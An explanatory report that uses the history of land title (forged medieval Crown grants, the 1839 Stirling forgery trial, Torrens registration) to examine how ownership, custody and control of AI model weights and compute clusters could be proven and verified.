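# Chain of title for AI: verifying who controls model weights and compute clusters

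## What is a chain of title, and what would one for AI have to show?

A chain of title is the sequence of transfers that links the present owner of a property to its first owner. Lawyers use it mostly for land. Before a sale, the buyer's lawyer collects the deeds (the signed documents by which each owner passed the land to the next), puts them in order and checks that each seller had received the land from the previous owner. The root of title is the document or event that lawyers accept as the start of the chain. In English law, a chain could usually go back no further than a Crown grant, a document by which the monarch first gave the land to a subject. People forged such grants, and many countries later replaced the bundle of deeds with a register of title, an official record in which the entry itself confers ownership.

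Similar questions now come up about advanced AI. A company may claim that it built a model, that it alone has the right to use it, and that nobody else has a copy. Another may claim to own ten thousand AI chips in a building somebody else runs. Lenders, customers and governments have reason to check such claims, and no single document settles them.

### One parcel, three sales

Suppose the Crown grants a field to Mary. Mary sells it to Tom, Tom sells it to Ruth, and Ruth sells it to Walter. Walter's right to the field depends on every earlier transfer being valid. If Tom forged Mary's signature, Mary never sold the field, so Tom had nothing to sell to Ruth and Ruth had nothing to sell to Walter. This is true even if Walter paid the full price and Ruth's signature on his deed is genuine. Lawyers call this rule nemo dat, short for a Latin phrase meaning that no one gives what they do not have.

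The facts in FindLaw's *Aurora Loan Services, LLC v. John Macelray Veatch, Admr., et al*, a 2011 judgment of the Supreme Court of Georgia, are close to the invented ones. Elsie Veatch owned a property near Atlanta and died in 1974. Her only heir died in March 2006. Later that year, two deeds in favour of Antonio Simpson appeared in the county records. One bore Elsie Veatch's signature from May 2006, 32 years after her death, and the other bore her son's, from a day when he was in a coma. Simpson then deeded the property to a man named Matthews, who borrowed $187,500 against it, and the lender's claim ended up with Aurora, a loan company. A court-appointed official thought that Aurora should keep its claim as an innocent purchaser, but the judges disagreed because Simpson never had title, so nobody after him had it either. It made no difference whether Aurora could have spotted the forgery.

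The New York Court of Appeals reasoned the same way in *Faison v Lewis* (2015), which concerned a bank's $269,332 mortgage on a house in Brooklyn. The court had to assume for the appeal that the disputed deed was a forgery, which nobody had yet proved. On that assumption, the deed was void from the start and broke the chain of title. Recording it added nothing, and no lapse of time could cure it. The bank had argued that titles need protection from very old claims, and the dissenting chief judge would have applied a six-year limit. The majority also distinguished forgery from trickery. When a swindler lies to an owner and the owner signs, the signature is real, so title passes until a court undoes the deal. Someone who buys in good faith before then may be safe.

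Nemo dat also covers movable goods, including AI chips. Under section 21 of the UK's *Sale of Goods Act 1979*, someone who buys goods from a non-owner selling without the owner's authority gets no better title than the seller had. There are exceptions, such as when the owner's conduct made the seller look authorised. *We Don't Buy Any Car.com*, by the law firm DWF, calls the result a minefield for lenders, whose borrowers sometimes sell assets they do not own.

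### Title, possession, custody and control

Title is the legal right to a thing. Possession is physical control of it, which a thief can have without title. English law has long had names for arrangements in which one party has title and another has possession, and *Digital Assets* (2023), a report by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, lists several. In a bailment, one person takes possession of a thing that belongs to another, usually for a specific purpose, as a garage does with a car. A lien is a right to keep a thing until somebody pays a debt. A company with another firm's chips in its racks might therefore have a right to keep them for a while without owning them.

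For AI, two further terms matter most, custody and control. Custody means holding the weights or chips, with or without a right to them. Control means the practical power to run, change, move or copy them, or to shut them off. A cloud company that stores an encrypted model without the key has custody of it but very little control, because it can delete the file but can't run the model.

In the law of digital assets, control has become a technical term that takes the place of possession. The Law Commission describes it as the ability to use an asset and to allow or prevent others' access to it. The Commission chose not to define control because it works differently in each technology. At its suggestion, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) set up a panel of lawyers and technical experts, whose *Report on Control of Digital Assets* is meant to help courts get from the facts of control to the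 question of ownership. The law firm DLA Piper, in *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026), relays an example from the report. Knowing the password to a bank account does not give someone control of the money, because deleting an entry in the bank's ledger leaves the bank's debt to the customer intact. But someone who holds the secret key to a bitcoin does control it, and can move it whatever a court has decided. An unencrypted copy of an AI model is closer to the bitcoin key in this respect, because anyone with the file and enough chips can run it and the rightful owner cannot turn it off.

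### Weights, clusters and clouds

Model weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that make up a trained AI model. Training software adjusts them until the model performs well, then saves them as files. A person who opens the files sees only numbers. Google (2025) calls models "an uninspectable collection of weights" and warns that an attacker can tamper with them in ways that harm their users.

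A compute cluster is a large group of AI chips networked to work as one machine. There is no agreed size at which a cluster should concern outsiders. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests thresholds of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, without choosing among them. A cloud provider is a company that runs clusters and rents access to them over a network. Its customers may never see the building, and the provider may not own the chips.

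Three technical tools recur in this report. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes hashing a model's weights to detect tampering. A digital signature is a code showing that the holder of a particular secret key approved a particular file. Attestation is a signed record, produced by hardware, of which device it is and what software it is running. Cloud providers already sell attestation, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it cannot yet withstand attack by a state that has physical possession of the machine.

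### How chips and weights differ from land

| | Land | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it move? | No | Yes, by truck or plane | Yes, over a network |
| Can someone copy it? | No | No; another chip is another object | Yes, exactly |
| What does a taker deprive the owner of? | The use of the land | The use of the chips | Secrecy and exclusivity; the owner's copy still works |
| What does a court order to return it achieve? | The owner has the land back | The owner has the chips back | Little, if the taker kept a copy |

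Weights differ from the other two in what economists call rivalry. The Law Commission describes a thing as rivalrous if one person's use of it necessarily interferes with another's. Chips are rivalrous even though several customers can share a cluster. (The Commission makes the same point about a large sofa.) Chips are also physical, bulky in quantity and made by very few factories, so they are fairly easy to track, at least compared with files. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 argument that compute is a good target for regulation because it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". None of this holds for weights once a copy is outside its holder's control. Two companies can run the same model in two countries without slowing each other down or knowing about each other.

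The Law Commission concluded that digital files, as generally designed, cannot be owned as personal property because they are not rivalrous. Twenty of the 35 respondents on the point agreed. The Cloud Legal Project at Queen Mary University of London objected that the holder of a file can use passwords and access controls to exclude everyone else. Careful AI labs do protect their weights this way. But exclusion is a matter of degree and can fail, whereas a thing is either rivalrous or not, and stronger controls do nothing about a copy that someone has already taken. The Commission accepted that someone might one day design rivalrous files.

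The *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* confirmed that a digital thing can be personal property even if it falls outside the two traditional classes, roughly physical objects and legal claims such as debts. Parliament left the courts to decide which digital things qualify, and they have been cautious so far. In a 2026 case that DLA Piper discusses, a judge struck out a claim for conversion of bitcoin because conversion, the usual civil claim against someone who takes another's goods, covers only tangible things. If a thief took a copy of a lab's weights, a conversion claim in England would probably fail too, and the lab would have to rely on contracts, confidentiality and intellectual property instead. So "title to the weights" is shorthand for whatever mixture of such rights a party can prove, while chips can be owned in the ordinary sense.

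### One model, six parties

The examples from here on use one invented case. Lab A trains a model, M. A financing company, B, owns the chips, and a cloud provider, C, runs them. A then offers M to the public through C and a second cloud provider, D, and lets a large customer, E, run M on E's own machines. Some months later, a company called F appears with a copy of M and claims a right to it.

Even before F arrives, title, custody and control are divided among several parties, which can be entirely proper. B has title to the chips but may never have seen them. C has custody of them and shares control with A, since A decides what to train and C can cut the power. A, C, D and E hold copies of M under contracts that presumably allow different things.

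F could defend its claim to the copy in several ways. It might say that E sold it the copy. If A's contract let E run M but not pass it on, that claim fails under nemo dat, because E had no right to transfer the copy. F might instead produce a licence with A's signature, and then somebody has to find out whether F forged the signature, got a real one by lying, or obtained it honestly. Or F might say that it trained M and that A stole it. Even if F loses, its copy will still run as well as A's, whereas if Walter loses his case over the field, he has to leave and Mary gets it back.

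Anyone who looks into F's claim could be asking four different things, and it pays to keep them separate:

- Who made this? (A, unless F's last story is true.)
- Who is entitled to it? (A, and C, D and E within the limits of their contracts.)
- Who can use it now? (All of them, and F.)
- Who else can?

Evidence that answers one of these questions often doesn't help answer the next. For example, A's digital signature on the weights is good evidence that A approved the file, but the same signature is equally valid on F's copy. The question of who else can use M differs from the others because answering it requires proof that nobody else can. A landowner can prove this with almost no effort, because if Mary is farming the field, nobody else is. But A's having a copy of M doesn't show how many other copies exist.

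### Who asks, and what they stand to lose

Buyers mostly want to know who made a model and whether the seller may sell it. Cisco, the network equipment company, warns in *Model Provenance Kit* that a model documented as trained from scratch may be a modified copy of somebody else's, and that the buyer can then inherit licence restrictions or export-control problems it never agreed to. Customers who only rent access want to know that they are getting the model they pay for. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, lists providers who swap in a weaker model without telling anyone. A customer of D who pays for M can't easily check that M is producing the answers.

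A lender to B is in much the same position as Aurora. The chips are its security, and they may be worth nothing to it if B, or the seller before B, never owned them. A lender to A faces a risk that no land lender does. Even if A's right to M is flawless, it can lose its value because F is giving copies to everyone.

Regulators need to know whom to hold responsible and whether the safeguards they have been told about apply to every copy. California's SB 53, as summarised in Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, requires developers of frontier models to publish, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. This gives regulators the developer's own description of its security, but doesn't show whether a copy got out anyway. Export-control officials care less about title than anyone else on this list, because a forbidden user may be renting chips from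 abroad even if the shipment's paperwork is faultless and the buyer is the true owner. If a copy of the weights has crossed the border, officials have no practical way to recover it.

Governments that have agreed to limit AI development need to know who else can use a model or a cluster, because a country that complies while its rival runs a hidden copy has given up an advantage for nothing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that monitoring how a model is used requires watching every running copy, and suggests keeping the weights at a few sites whose security the other side can check. It adds that security able to stop the most capable states could take many years to build. Chip use can be accounted for in a way that copies of weights cannot. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could show that it did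 not train a forbidden model by producing receipts for all the work its data centres did and showing that they add up to the centres' full capacity. This only accounts for declared chips, however. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to gather evidence about the use of known clusters, but treats undeclared clusters as a separate problem that it does not address.

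Finally, A has to ask the same questions about its own model. It wants to know whether F's copy came from exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of weights, and if so whether the leak was at C, D, E or A itself. It also has to prove to a court or a customer that M is its work, using records made before anyone disputed this. A stands to lose the exclusivity that its customers and investors pay for, along with any safeguards that exist only in its own service, since F can run M without them.

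## How were forged Crown grants made, and how were they found out?

Lab A will need records that it made before anyone disputed its claim to M. Medieval monasteries needed such records for their land, and many that lacked them forged them later.

The usual record of a grant was a charter, a sheet of parchment bearing the wax seal of the king or lord who was granting land or a right, such as holding a court or collecting tolls. Whoever received the grant kept the charter. According to *Charter Forgeries in Medieval England and Royalty's Response* (Lin Zhiqiang, 2022), the English Crown kept no copies of its own before the thirteenth century. The main evidence for a Crown grant was therefore held by the people who gained from it, and a king who wanted to know what his predecessors had given away had to rely on memory or on what the holders chose to show him.

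### Why monks forged

The Norman Conquest of 1066 gave England a new king, who treated all land as held from him, and new lords who knew little about existing rights. Churches had a lot to lose, since they held more than a quarter of the land when William the Conqueror surveyed his kingdom twenty years later.

The best-known explanation of what they did next is by the historian Michael Clanchy, in *From Memory to Written Record* (1979). *The evolution of forgery in the twelfth century* sets out his account before testing it. Old monasteries had held their lands for generations on the strength of custom and vaguely worded documents. Royal judges increasingly wanted specific documents, so the monks wrote them. In Clanchy's view, many forged charters recorded rights that the monastery really had, in a form that courts would now accept. He calls the forgers "experts entrenched at the centre of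 literary and intellectual culture".

If he is right, catching a forgery settles less than one might think. The document is false, but the right may be real. (A lab that lost its training logs and wrote new ones from memory would be doing something similar.)

*The evolution of forgery* accepts this account for ancient houses such as St Albans and Glastonbury, but argues that it doesn't fit much of the twelfth-century evidence. The essay looks at newly founded priories in southern England, which had no ancient past to recast. They forged documents about events only a few years old, often because a local landowner had promised the same property to two churches. The clergy were also not always the legal experts. Local landholders ran the courts that heard most land cases, and they judged by unwritten custom, so knowing Latin did little to help a monk there. One abbot of Bury St Edmunds kept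 a knight to handle legal business.

Lin thinks some historians have sympathised with the forgers too much. Canterbury used forged charters to beat York in the contest to lead the English Church, and the monks of Durham produced one during a struggle with their bishop. Ancient foundations also drew pilgrims, who brought money. Forgers with these motives don't seem to have been reluctant. Different explanations probably fit different religious houses, and the document alone rarely shows which one applies.

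### Counting the forgeries

According to Lin, forgers mostly worked from a genuine charter. They copied it with the names, dates or property changed, scraped off some of the ink and wrote in more favourable wording, or moved its seal to a new document. The resulting documents mixed true and false details, which makes forgeries hard to count.

The most familiar count concerns Edward the Confessor, who reigned until January 1066. In 1968 the historian Peter Sawyer published a list of Anglo-Saxon charters with scholars' opinions of each, and Clanchy used it to sort the 164 in Edward's name. He classed 44 as forged, 64 as genuine and 56 as uncertain. Lin went through an updated version of Sawyer's list and found at least 64 definite forgeries. Lin also suspects that Clanchy counted some doctored charters as genuine. In one, Edward confirms a gift by his mother to a monastery in Winchester, and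 somebody has added a final sentence that throws in ten hides of land at Hayling. (A hide was nominally enough to support a household.)

Westminster Abbey has the most notorious collection. Lin reports that 33 of its 41 charters from Edward are forgeries, but *Post-conquest forgeries of charters* (Mason, 1988), the source of that figure, describes only some of the 33 as outright forgeries. All 33 show signs of later handiwork, but some may be copies of genuine grants, and others are genuine grants that somebody expanded.

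Historians identified the Westminster workshop by its seals and handwriting. Clerks made seals by pressing an engraved metal die into soft wax, so every impression from one die shares its quirks. Researchers compared the surviving seals of Edward and the first two Norman kings and picked out those made with forged dies. They then compared the handwriting on the charters that carried these seals and found that the same people had written charters for several monasteries, with the largest group at Westminster. Historians identified these scribes from the abbey's everyday documents, which included deeds they had written for its abbots. The scribes were working in the 1150s, so they can't have written charters for Edward, who died in 1066.

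Sharing a die helped the forgers at first, since anyone who compared two of their seals of Edward would have found a perfect match. But once one forgery was discovered, every charter with that seal came under suspicion.

### Breamore Priory

Breamore was a small, poor priory in Hampshire, dating from the 1130s. Its canons (priests who lived together under a religious rule) had a forged charter in which Henry I, who died in 1135, supposedly confirmed their property. No one identified the forgery in print until Nicholas Vincent's edition of the charters of Henry II in 2020.

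*The evolution of forgery* notes that Henry I's scribes seldom called him duke of Normandy, as this charter does, and never confirmed property that the recipient might acquire in the future. The parchment is the right shape and has a slit for a seal, but the handwriting is awkward. The writer seems to have been imitating the strokes of royal scribes without being used to them, and the capital M in one witness's name is oddly formed.

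Nearly all the property in the charter was in dispute. A landowner called Ingelram had apparently promised his church and land at Whitsbury to the canons of Breamore, then become a monk at Reading and given the property to Reading Abbey instead. Christchurch Priory claimed the canons' land at Stanpit and the church at Sopley, which had come from a knight named Orricus, who may have had no right to give it. Breamore's rivals generally held the disputed property.

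The canons wanted a confirmation from Henry II, Henry I's grandson. A confirmation endorsed what an earlier king had granted, so they had to show an earlier grant. Vincent suggests that they forged one as a model for the new king's scribes, which is plausible because the forgery and the confirmation are very similar. The scribes cut the promise about future property and some of the churchmen's phrasing, which must have sounded wrong to them, and kept most of the rest. Henry II's charter is therefore genuine, but it endorses a charter that Henry I never issued.

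The scribes made the fraud harder to detect by removing the best clue, wording that no royal clerk would have used, from the version with the real seal. Anyone who later examined Henry II's charter would have found the right handwriting and phrasing. That proves Henry II issued it, but not that Breamore had ever owned anything at Whitsbury, and the scribes seem to have had little except the canons' own parchment to go on. A buyer who checked only the latest document would have found a genuine royal charter and missed the false root of title behind it.

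The canons did get something out of it. In 1164 Henry II asked Reading to let them have the church at Whitsbury, in return for five pounds of incense a year and an oath of loyalty from each prior. They got the church through the king's favour rather than by winning in court, and Reading kept the land. They did worse at Sopley, where a church synod cancelled a genuine charter from the bishop of Winchester because he had issued it without knowing the facts. A later settlement gave Christchurch the church and Breamore forty pounds of wax a year. Breamore had to hand over its documents about Sopley but could keep any that also covered other property, which is presumably why the forged charter survives.

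Christchurch was no more scrupulous, and forged charters of King Stephen and Henry II to defend its claim to Stanpit. The charters traced its ownership back to a time before Breamore existed.

Coventry's monastery used the same method for over a century. Lin writes that its head used forged charters to win recognition from Henry I between 1107 and 1111. The monks later doubled the amount of forged material and had Stephen and Henry II confirm that as well. In the thirteenth century, Henry III's clerks copied it into the royal records. After that, anyone who checked Coventry's claims against the king's own records would have found a match.

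### What the Crown's safeguards caught and missed

Kings had reasons not to examine grants too closely. They charged for confirmations, and Bury St Edmunds paid Richard I 1,000 marks for one in 1189, then paid again in 1198. Lin adds that a monastery which asked the king to confirm its rights was also admitting that they came from the Crown. Still, the Crown had four main defences against forgery, and each had some success.

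Seals were the oldest check on forged grants. A charter without one was suspect, and comparing a clumsy copy with a real impression might expose it. But a seal shows only that somebody had the die, or had a genuine seal to transfer. (A stolen key creates a similar problem for digital signatures.) The forgers at Westminster made their own dies. Kings punished forgers, and in 1352 Edward III made counterfeiting the great seal or the privy seal treason, which carried the death penalty. This may have deterred people, but it didn't help a clerk tell whether a charter was genuine.

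In 1187 the Crown did not yet enrol its grants, that is, keep copies of them. That year the abbot of Bury St Edmunds and the archbishop of Canterbury both claimed the right to try a killing on a Suffolk manor, and each had a charter from Edward the Confessor read aloud. Henry II had nothing to check the charters against, so he told the two men that whoever could take the right should have it, and walked out. Early in the next century the Chancery, the king's writing office, began copying the documents it sent out onto parchment rolls. A clerk could then look up a recent grant, and a forger who invented one risked being caught when no entry matched it. The rolls did not help with older grants, which is one reason to forge in the name of a long-dead king. Unlike a register of title, they recorded only what the Crown had issued.

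Officials also sometimes trusted the rolls too much. In 1272 Henry III told the Pope that the prior of Christ Church, Canterbury, had shown forged royal letters in Rome. He was certain because his government recorded everything it issued, and his clerks had searched the rolls very carefully. But the letters were genuine, and modern historians have found them on the roll for 1265, where the clerks had missed them.

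Confirmation by inspection is known as inspeximus, Latin for "we have inspected". The holder brought an old charter to the Chancery, and the king issued a new one that repeated the old text word for word and confirmed it. If a monk later scraped out "ten" and wrote "twenty", comparing it with the king's copy would reveal the change. The copy also protected the holder if the original rotted or burned. But an inspection was only as reliable as the inspector's ability to date the parchment. King John had doubts about a charter from Bury, and could only ask why the monks hadn't produced it before. Between 1278 and 1294 Edward I made landholders across England show their authority for the rights they used. They brought in a mass of old charters, and Lin finds that the lawyers argued over whether the wording covered the right, not whether the charters were real. The citizens of Barnstaple, in Devon,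 were still getting royal confirmation for forged charters in the fifteenth century.

One defence against forgery required no knowledge of seals or handwriting. For an agreement between two people, a scribe wrote the text twice on one sheet, wrote a word in large letters between the copies, and cut through the word along a wavy or jagged line. Each side took a piece. In a dispute, they put the pieces together, and a forged piece would not fit along the cut. From 1195, for land settlements made before its judges, the royal court had its scribes write a third copy at the foot of the sheet, which it kept. If one party altered his copy, or claimed that the other side had altered theirs, the court could compare both with its own.

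Such a document was good evidence that two people had agreed to certain words, but it did not show that either of them owned the land, and an impostor could come to court in the owner's name. It also offered little protection against forged Crown grants, because a king's charter was normally a single sheet with no other half to match.

### The Stirling case

A Scottish trial in 1839 shows the uses and limits of a register of copies against a forged grant. Turnbull published the evidence that year in *The Stirling Peerage*, with an introduction openly hostile to the accused.

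This chain of title began with a genuine grant of Nova Scotia, which James VI of Scotland made to Sir William Alexander in 1621. Charles I renewed the grant and made him Earl of Stirling in 1633. The originals are lost, but copies survive in the Register of the Great Seal, the Scottish Crown's record of its charters. The earldom could pass only through the male line, and nobody had held it since 1739. Alexander Humphrys, an Englishman, claimed descent from the first earl through his mother, so he could not inherit under those terms.

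He therefore relied on a charter of 7 December 1639, in which Charles I had supposedly granted everything again on new terms, so that a daughter could inherit if the male line failed. Nobody ever produced this charter. Humphrys had only an "excerpt", a partial copy in Latin. In 1829 he asked Scotland's main civil court to accept it as proof of what the lost original contained. The court dismissed the case in 1830 and a second attempt in 1833.

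Humphrys had better luck in Scotland, where a person could ask a jury to declare him somebody's heir. If no rival appeared, the jury heard only one side. One jury declared him his mother's heir in 1826, and another declared him the first earl's heir in 1830. In July 1831 a third jury, made up mostly of lawyers, found him heir to the earl's American lands. Officials then invested him with the territory in a ceremony at Edinburgh Castle, as the old charters allowed.

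Four days later Humphrys issued a prospectus. Calling himself "the Earl of Stirling", he offered land in Nova Scotia, New Brunswick and Canada from an office near Parliament in London. The price was two to twenty shillings an acre, and the land included a particularly fine tract of a million acres. He gave the genealogist who had helped him 16,000 acres and made him a baronet. The advertisements emphasised the jury's verdict, which helped Humphrys as Henry II's charter had helped Breamore. The verdict was real, and a buyer who relied on it would never see the evidence behind it. The government let it be known that it did not recognise his claim to the land.

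The Crown went to court to overturn the findings of heirship, and in December 1836 a judge held that Humphrys had failed to prove two links in his family tree. The following April, a packet of family papers that helped his case reached a London firm by post. In July an old map of Canada turned up at the Paris home of Mademoiselle Le Normand, a bookseller, with notes on the back that supported his descent. The supposed writers included two French bishops and Louis XV. Humphrys had acknowledged owing Le Normand 400,000 francs, which he would start repaying when he came into his property.

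In April 1839 he went on trial in Edinburgh for forgery. The Crown began with the registers. A note in the margin of the excerpt cited volume 57 of the Register of the Great Seal, which was missing its first twelve leaves. Archivists worked out what the leaves had contained from two old indexes, which listed 32 documents, none of them from 1639. The defence replied that clerks had compiled the indexes long afterwards, and that one of them left out four charters.

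The search of the earlier stages was more convincing. Before a grant of land and titles reached the great seal, the king signed a draft, which led to orders under two lesser seals, so a grant left records in several offices. The searchers found nothing for Stirling in any of them. They did find the papers for two charters that the king granted to the city of Edinburgh and a local hospital on 11 December 1639, four days after the supposed grant to Stirling, so records from that week had survived. Even then, Thomas Thomson, who ran the national archives, was more cautious than Henry III's clerks had been. He called the missing entry only a presumption, because a register can have gaps.

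The excerpt's contents counted more heavily against it. Its first witness was Archbishop Spottiswood, as Chancellor of Scotland, but he had given up that office in November 1638. It ended with a full list of witnesses, which only a finished charter had, and the words "per signetum", which belonged to an earlier stage of the paperwork. Richard Mackenzie, an official with 36 years in the profession, was certain that a genuine document could not contain both. The note in the margin called the register "Reg. Mag. Sig.", a title that Thomson had introduced when he had the volumes rebound from about 1806. One archivist thought the note was in the same hand and ink as the rest, which would make the whole excerpt at most about thirty years old.

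The physical evidence was weaker. The paper was uniformly brown, including under the stitching, where it should have stayed paler, and Thomson thought the ink looked too fresh for it. But a clerk who doubted the excerpt's age could not swear that it was less than a hundred years old. The clerk also thought the marginal note was slightly darker than the text, so somebody might have added it later. The defence suggested that the excerpt came from Ireland or England, and the experts admitted that they knew little about the handwriting of either country in that period.

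The Spectator reported the verdict on 11 May 1839. The jurors unanimously found the excerpt to be a forgery. By a majority, they found it not proven that Humphrys had forged it or had used it knowing it was forged. They reached the same verdict on the writings on the map. Not proven was a form of acquittal in Scotland, so he went free. The newspaper adds that the jury found the family papers from London "were not forgeries". This may overstate the finding, since a jury could also reach the weaker conclusion that nobody had proved them forged.

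Public sympathy was with Humphrys, who groaned and collapsed when he heard the verdict. An old friend, a colonel on the army staff in Ireland, had sat beside him in the dock through the trial. His defenders mostly argued about the French papers, saying that two eminent Frenchmen, one of them the head of the national archives, had vouched for the handwriting on the map. They complained that the Crown had blocked his attempts to have evidence taken in Paris, then prosecuted him over documents that only people in Paris could judge. They also claimed that no one could have forged so much in the few months available, and that the map looked different after its time in official hands in Edinburgh. If the Crown did block the Paris evidence, that complaint is fair, because an Edinburgh jury was badly placed to recognise a French bishop's handwriting. But it has no bearing on the 1639 charter, for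 which Humphrys had only a copy with the wrong chancellor and an impossible ending.

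## How did public registers replace the chain of documents?

A chain of title could fail even if nobody had forged anything. If Ruth's deeds burned with her house, Walter's lawyer had nothing to check, although Ruth still owned the field. Somebody might have a right to the land that didn't appear in any of the papers, or the seller might already have transferred the land to someone else. English owners kept their own deeds or left them with a solicitor, so a dishonest seller could choose which ones a buyer saw.

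### The Pilcher family's money

In 1830 Jeremiah Pilcher put £8,373 in trust for himself and then for his children. In 1851 three trustees lent the money to Robert Rawlins, a solicitor, who mortgaged land to them that included a property at Whitchurch. A mortgage then conveyed the land itself to the lender until the borrower repaid. Two of the trustees died in 1853, which left the third, W. H. Pilcher, as the only holder of the deeds.

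In April 1856 Rawlins offered Whitchurch as security to two new lenders, Stockwell and Lamb. He showed them a summary of the title that stopped before the 1851 mortgage, and they lent him £10,000. On the same day W. H. Pilcher signed a deed that gave Whitchurch back to Rawlins. The two men kept the deed hidden and apparently shared the £10,000. In 1861 W. H. Pilcher mortgaged another part of the trust's security as his own, and this time a lawyer who examined titles for the Court of Chancery accepted the false summary. W. H. Pilcher went on paying the trust's interest until 1864. The family began to uncover the fraud the next year, when they asked for the deeds and got a box containing only two.

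Every signature was genuine. The children had an equitable interest, which meant that the trustees held the legal title but had to use it for the children's benefit. English courts enforced such interests against later owners, except those who had paid for the legal title without knowing of the trust or having reason to know. In January 1872 the appeal judges held that the new lenders, Stockwell and Lamb, came within this exception and could keep their security. Their success depended on a deed that the swindlers had hidden from them and that the children had not seen at the time either. Without it, the legal title would have stayed with W. H. Pilcher, and Rawlins could not have passed it to the lenders.

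### Seventy thousand deeds

The British colony of South Australia imported English land law and soon had too many documents. According to The Spectator's *Titles in South Australia* (1859), the registry office in Adelaide held 70,000 deeds for a population of 110,000, not counting the Crown's original grants or anything older than the registry. Even after a careful search, the next buyer's solicitor had to go through the same documents again.

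Robert Torrens, a customs official who entered the colony's parliament in 1857, campaigned on this issue. *Delenda Est Carthago!* (Croucher, 2008) describes the cases he used. In one, buyers acquired a bankrupt man's South Australian land by relying on orders from a court in India that had handled his affairs. They added £5,000 worth of houses and other improvements to 134 acres that had been worth £150. On plots in Adelaide worth up to £1,500, others spent at least £7,000 on buildings that included a bishop's palace, a chapel and a school. The colony's Supreme Court then ruled that all of it belonged to the bankrupt's heir. Torrens estimated that the heir recovered land worth about £1,600, along with £12,000 worth of improvements made by other people.

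Torrens also told a crowd about a plasterer who had come out on the same ship and saved for years to buy land with his brother-in-law. They lost it all to a bad title, and the brother-in-law went insane. Torrens was campaigning when he told these stories, and Croucher counts self-interest among his motives, since he acquired a good deal of land himself. But deeds really had piled up in Adelaide. Torrens thought the root problem was that each owner's title derived from the previous owner's.

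### Shorter searches, public copies and insurance

One remedy is to limit how far back a buyer has to look. By the nineteenth century, English lawyers expected a seller to show sixty years of title. Parliament cut the period to forty years in 1874, thirty in 1925 and fifteen in 1969. A lawyer buying unregistered land today finds a deed at least fifteen years old that deals with the whole property, treats it as the root of title and checks every transfer since. This saves a lot of work, but the limit governs only what the seller must produce, so a deed forged twenty years ago is still void. Time limits on lawsuits remove much of the danger, because an owner who has been out of possession of unregistered land for twelve years can usually no longer sue to get it back.

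Another remedy is to record deeds in a public office, which keeps copies and an index. Most such systems also penalise buyers who don't record their deeds. If Mary sells her field to Tom, who doesn't record his deed, and then sells it again to Ruth, who knows nothing of Tom and records hers, Ruth usually owns the field. Recording deals well with lost deeds and double sales. Stockwell and Lamb could have found the 1851 mortgage, which mentioned the trust, in a public index. However, the clerks generally file what people bring them without checking whether it is valid, and the judges held in *Faison* that recording a forged deed doesn't make it valid. The buyer still has to read the deeds and work out who owns the land. South Australia already had an office of this kind, and Torrens wanted to get rid of its 70,000 deeds.

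Americans mostly kept recorded deeds and added title insurance. In 1868 Pennsylvania's highest court ruled that a conveyancer who had relied on a lawyer's mistaken advice about a claim on a property did not have to pay for the buyer's loss. Eight years later, businessmen in Philadelphia founded a company to insure against such losses. A title insurer searches the records, lists the problems it finds and excludes them from the policy. For a single premium, it promises to defend the buyer's title in court and to pay, up to a limit, if a defect that predates the policy turns up. The policy doesn't change who owns the land. If Tom forged Mary's signature and sold her field to Ruth, Mary gets it back and the insurer pays Ruth. Each time land is sold, the new buyer needs another search and another policy.

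### Title by registration

Torrens's Act, which became law in early 1858, made the official entry the source of ownership. Land that a settler bought from the Crown already had a single clean document. For the rest, somebody had to examine the old chain one last time. The Spectator sets out the steps for a sale:

1. The seller gave the registrar every document that affected the title.
2. If the title looked good, officials advertised the coming transfer for between one month and a year. Anyone with a claim could enter a caveat, a formal objection.
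3. If it looked as though some interested people might not know, the officials publicised the sale more widely and waited between two months and three years. They could reject a plainly bad title.
4. If nobody objected, the buyer got a new grant from the Crown, which the magazine called "a compact title behind which no man need look".

At first, the registrar destroyed the old grant at each sale and issued a new one, so every owner held directly from the Crown. Amendments soon changed this procedure but kept the principle that a buyer's title comes from registration, not from the previous owner.

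Examining a chain once is much cheaper than examining it at every sale, but a mistake in that one examination does more harm. If the registrar had accepted Breamore's charter, the priory would have had a perfect title to Whitsbury and Reading would have lost its land for good. The Act therefore let a wronged owner sue whoever had sold the land and, if that failed, recover its full value from a fund. A small percentage levied on land that came under the Act paid for the fund.

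Lawyers later summed up the system in three principles, which an English registrar, Theodore Ruoff, named in the 1950s. The mirror principle is that the register should show everything that affects a piece of land. In South Australia an unregistered mortgage had no legal effect, so Rawlins could not have hidden the first mortgage from his second lenders. Real registers don't show everything. In England, for example, short leases and the rights of some people living on the land can bind a buyer without appearing on the register.

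Under the curtain principle, buyers need not look into matters behind the register, especially trusts. This makes buying simpler, but it can leave people like the Pilcher children exposed to a dishonest trustee unless somebody has entered a warning on the register. Under the indemnity principle, the system compensates people for losses caused by its mistakes.

### When someone registers a forged transfer

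A registered owner's protection against rival claims to the land is called indefeasibility. Judges took decades to settle when this protection begins if the transfer was forged.

Scott (1999), in *Indefeasibility of Title and the Registrar's 'Unwelcome' s81 Powers*, describes how the question reached the Privy Council, the London court that heard final appeals from the colonies, in *Gibbs v Messer* (1891). Mrs Messer owned registered land in Victoria. While she was abroad, her solicitor, Cresswell, forged a transfer of it to a fictitious Hugh Cameron. He then signed as Cameron to mortgage the land to the McIntyres, who registered their mortgage without knowing of the fraud. The judges ordered the mortgage removed from the register because, in their view, the Act protected people who dealt with a registered owner, and the McIntyres had dealt only with a forger. But a forged transfer could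 become the root of a good title for the next honest buyer. Lawyers call this deferred indefeasibility because protection starts one sale later.

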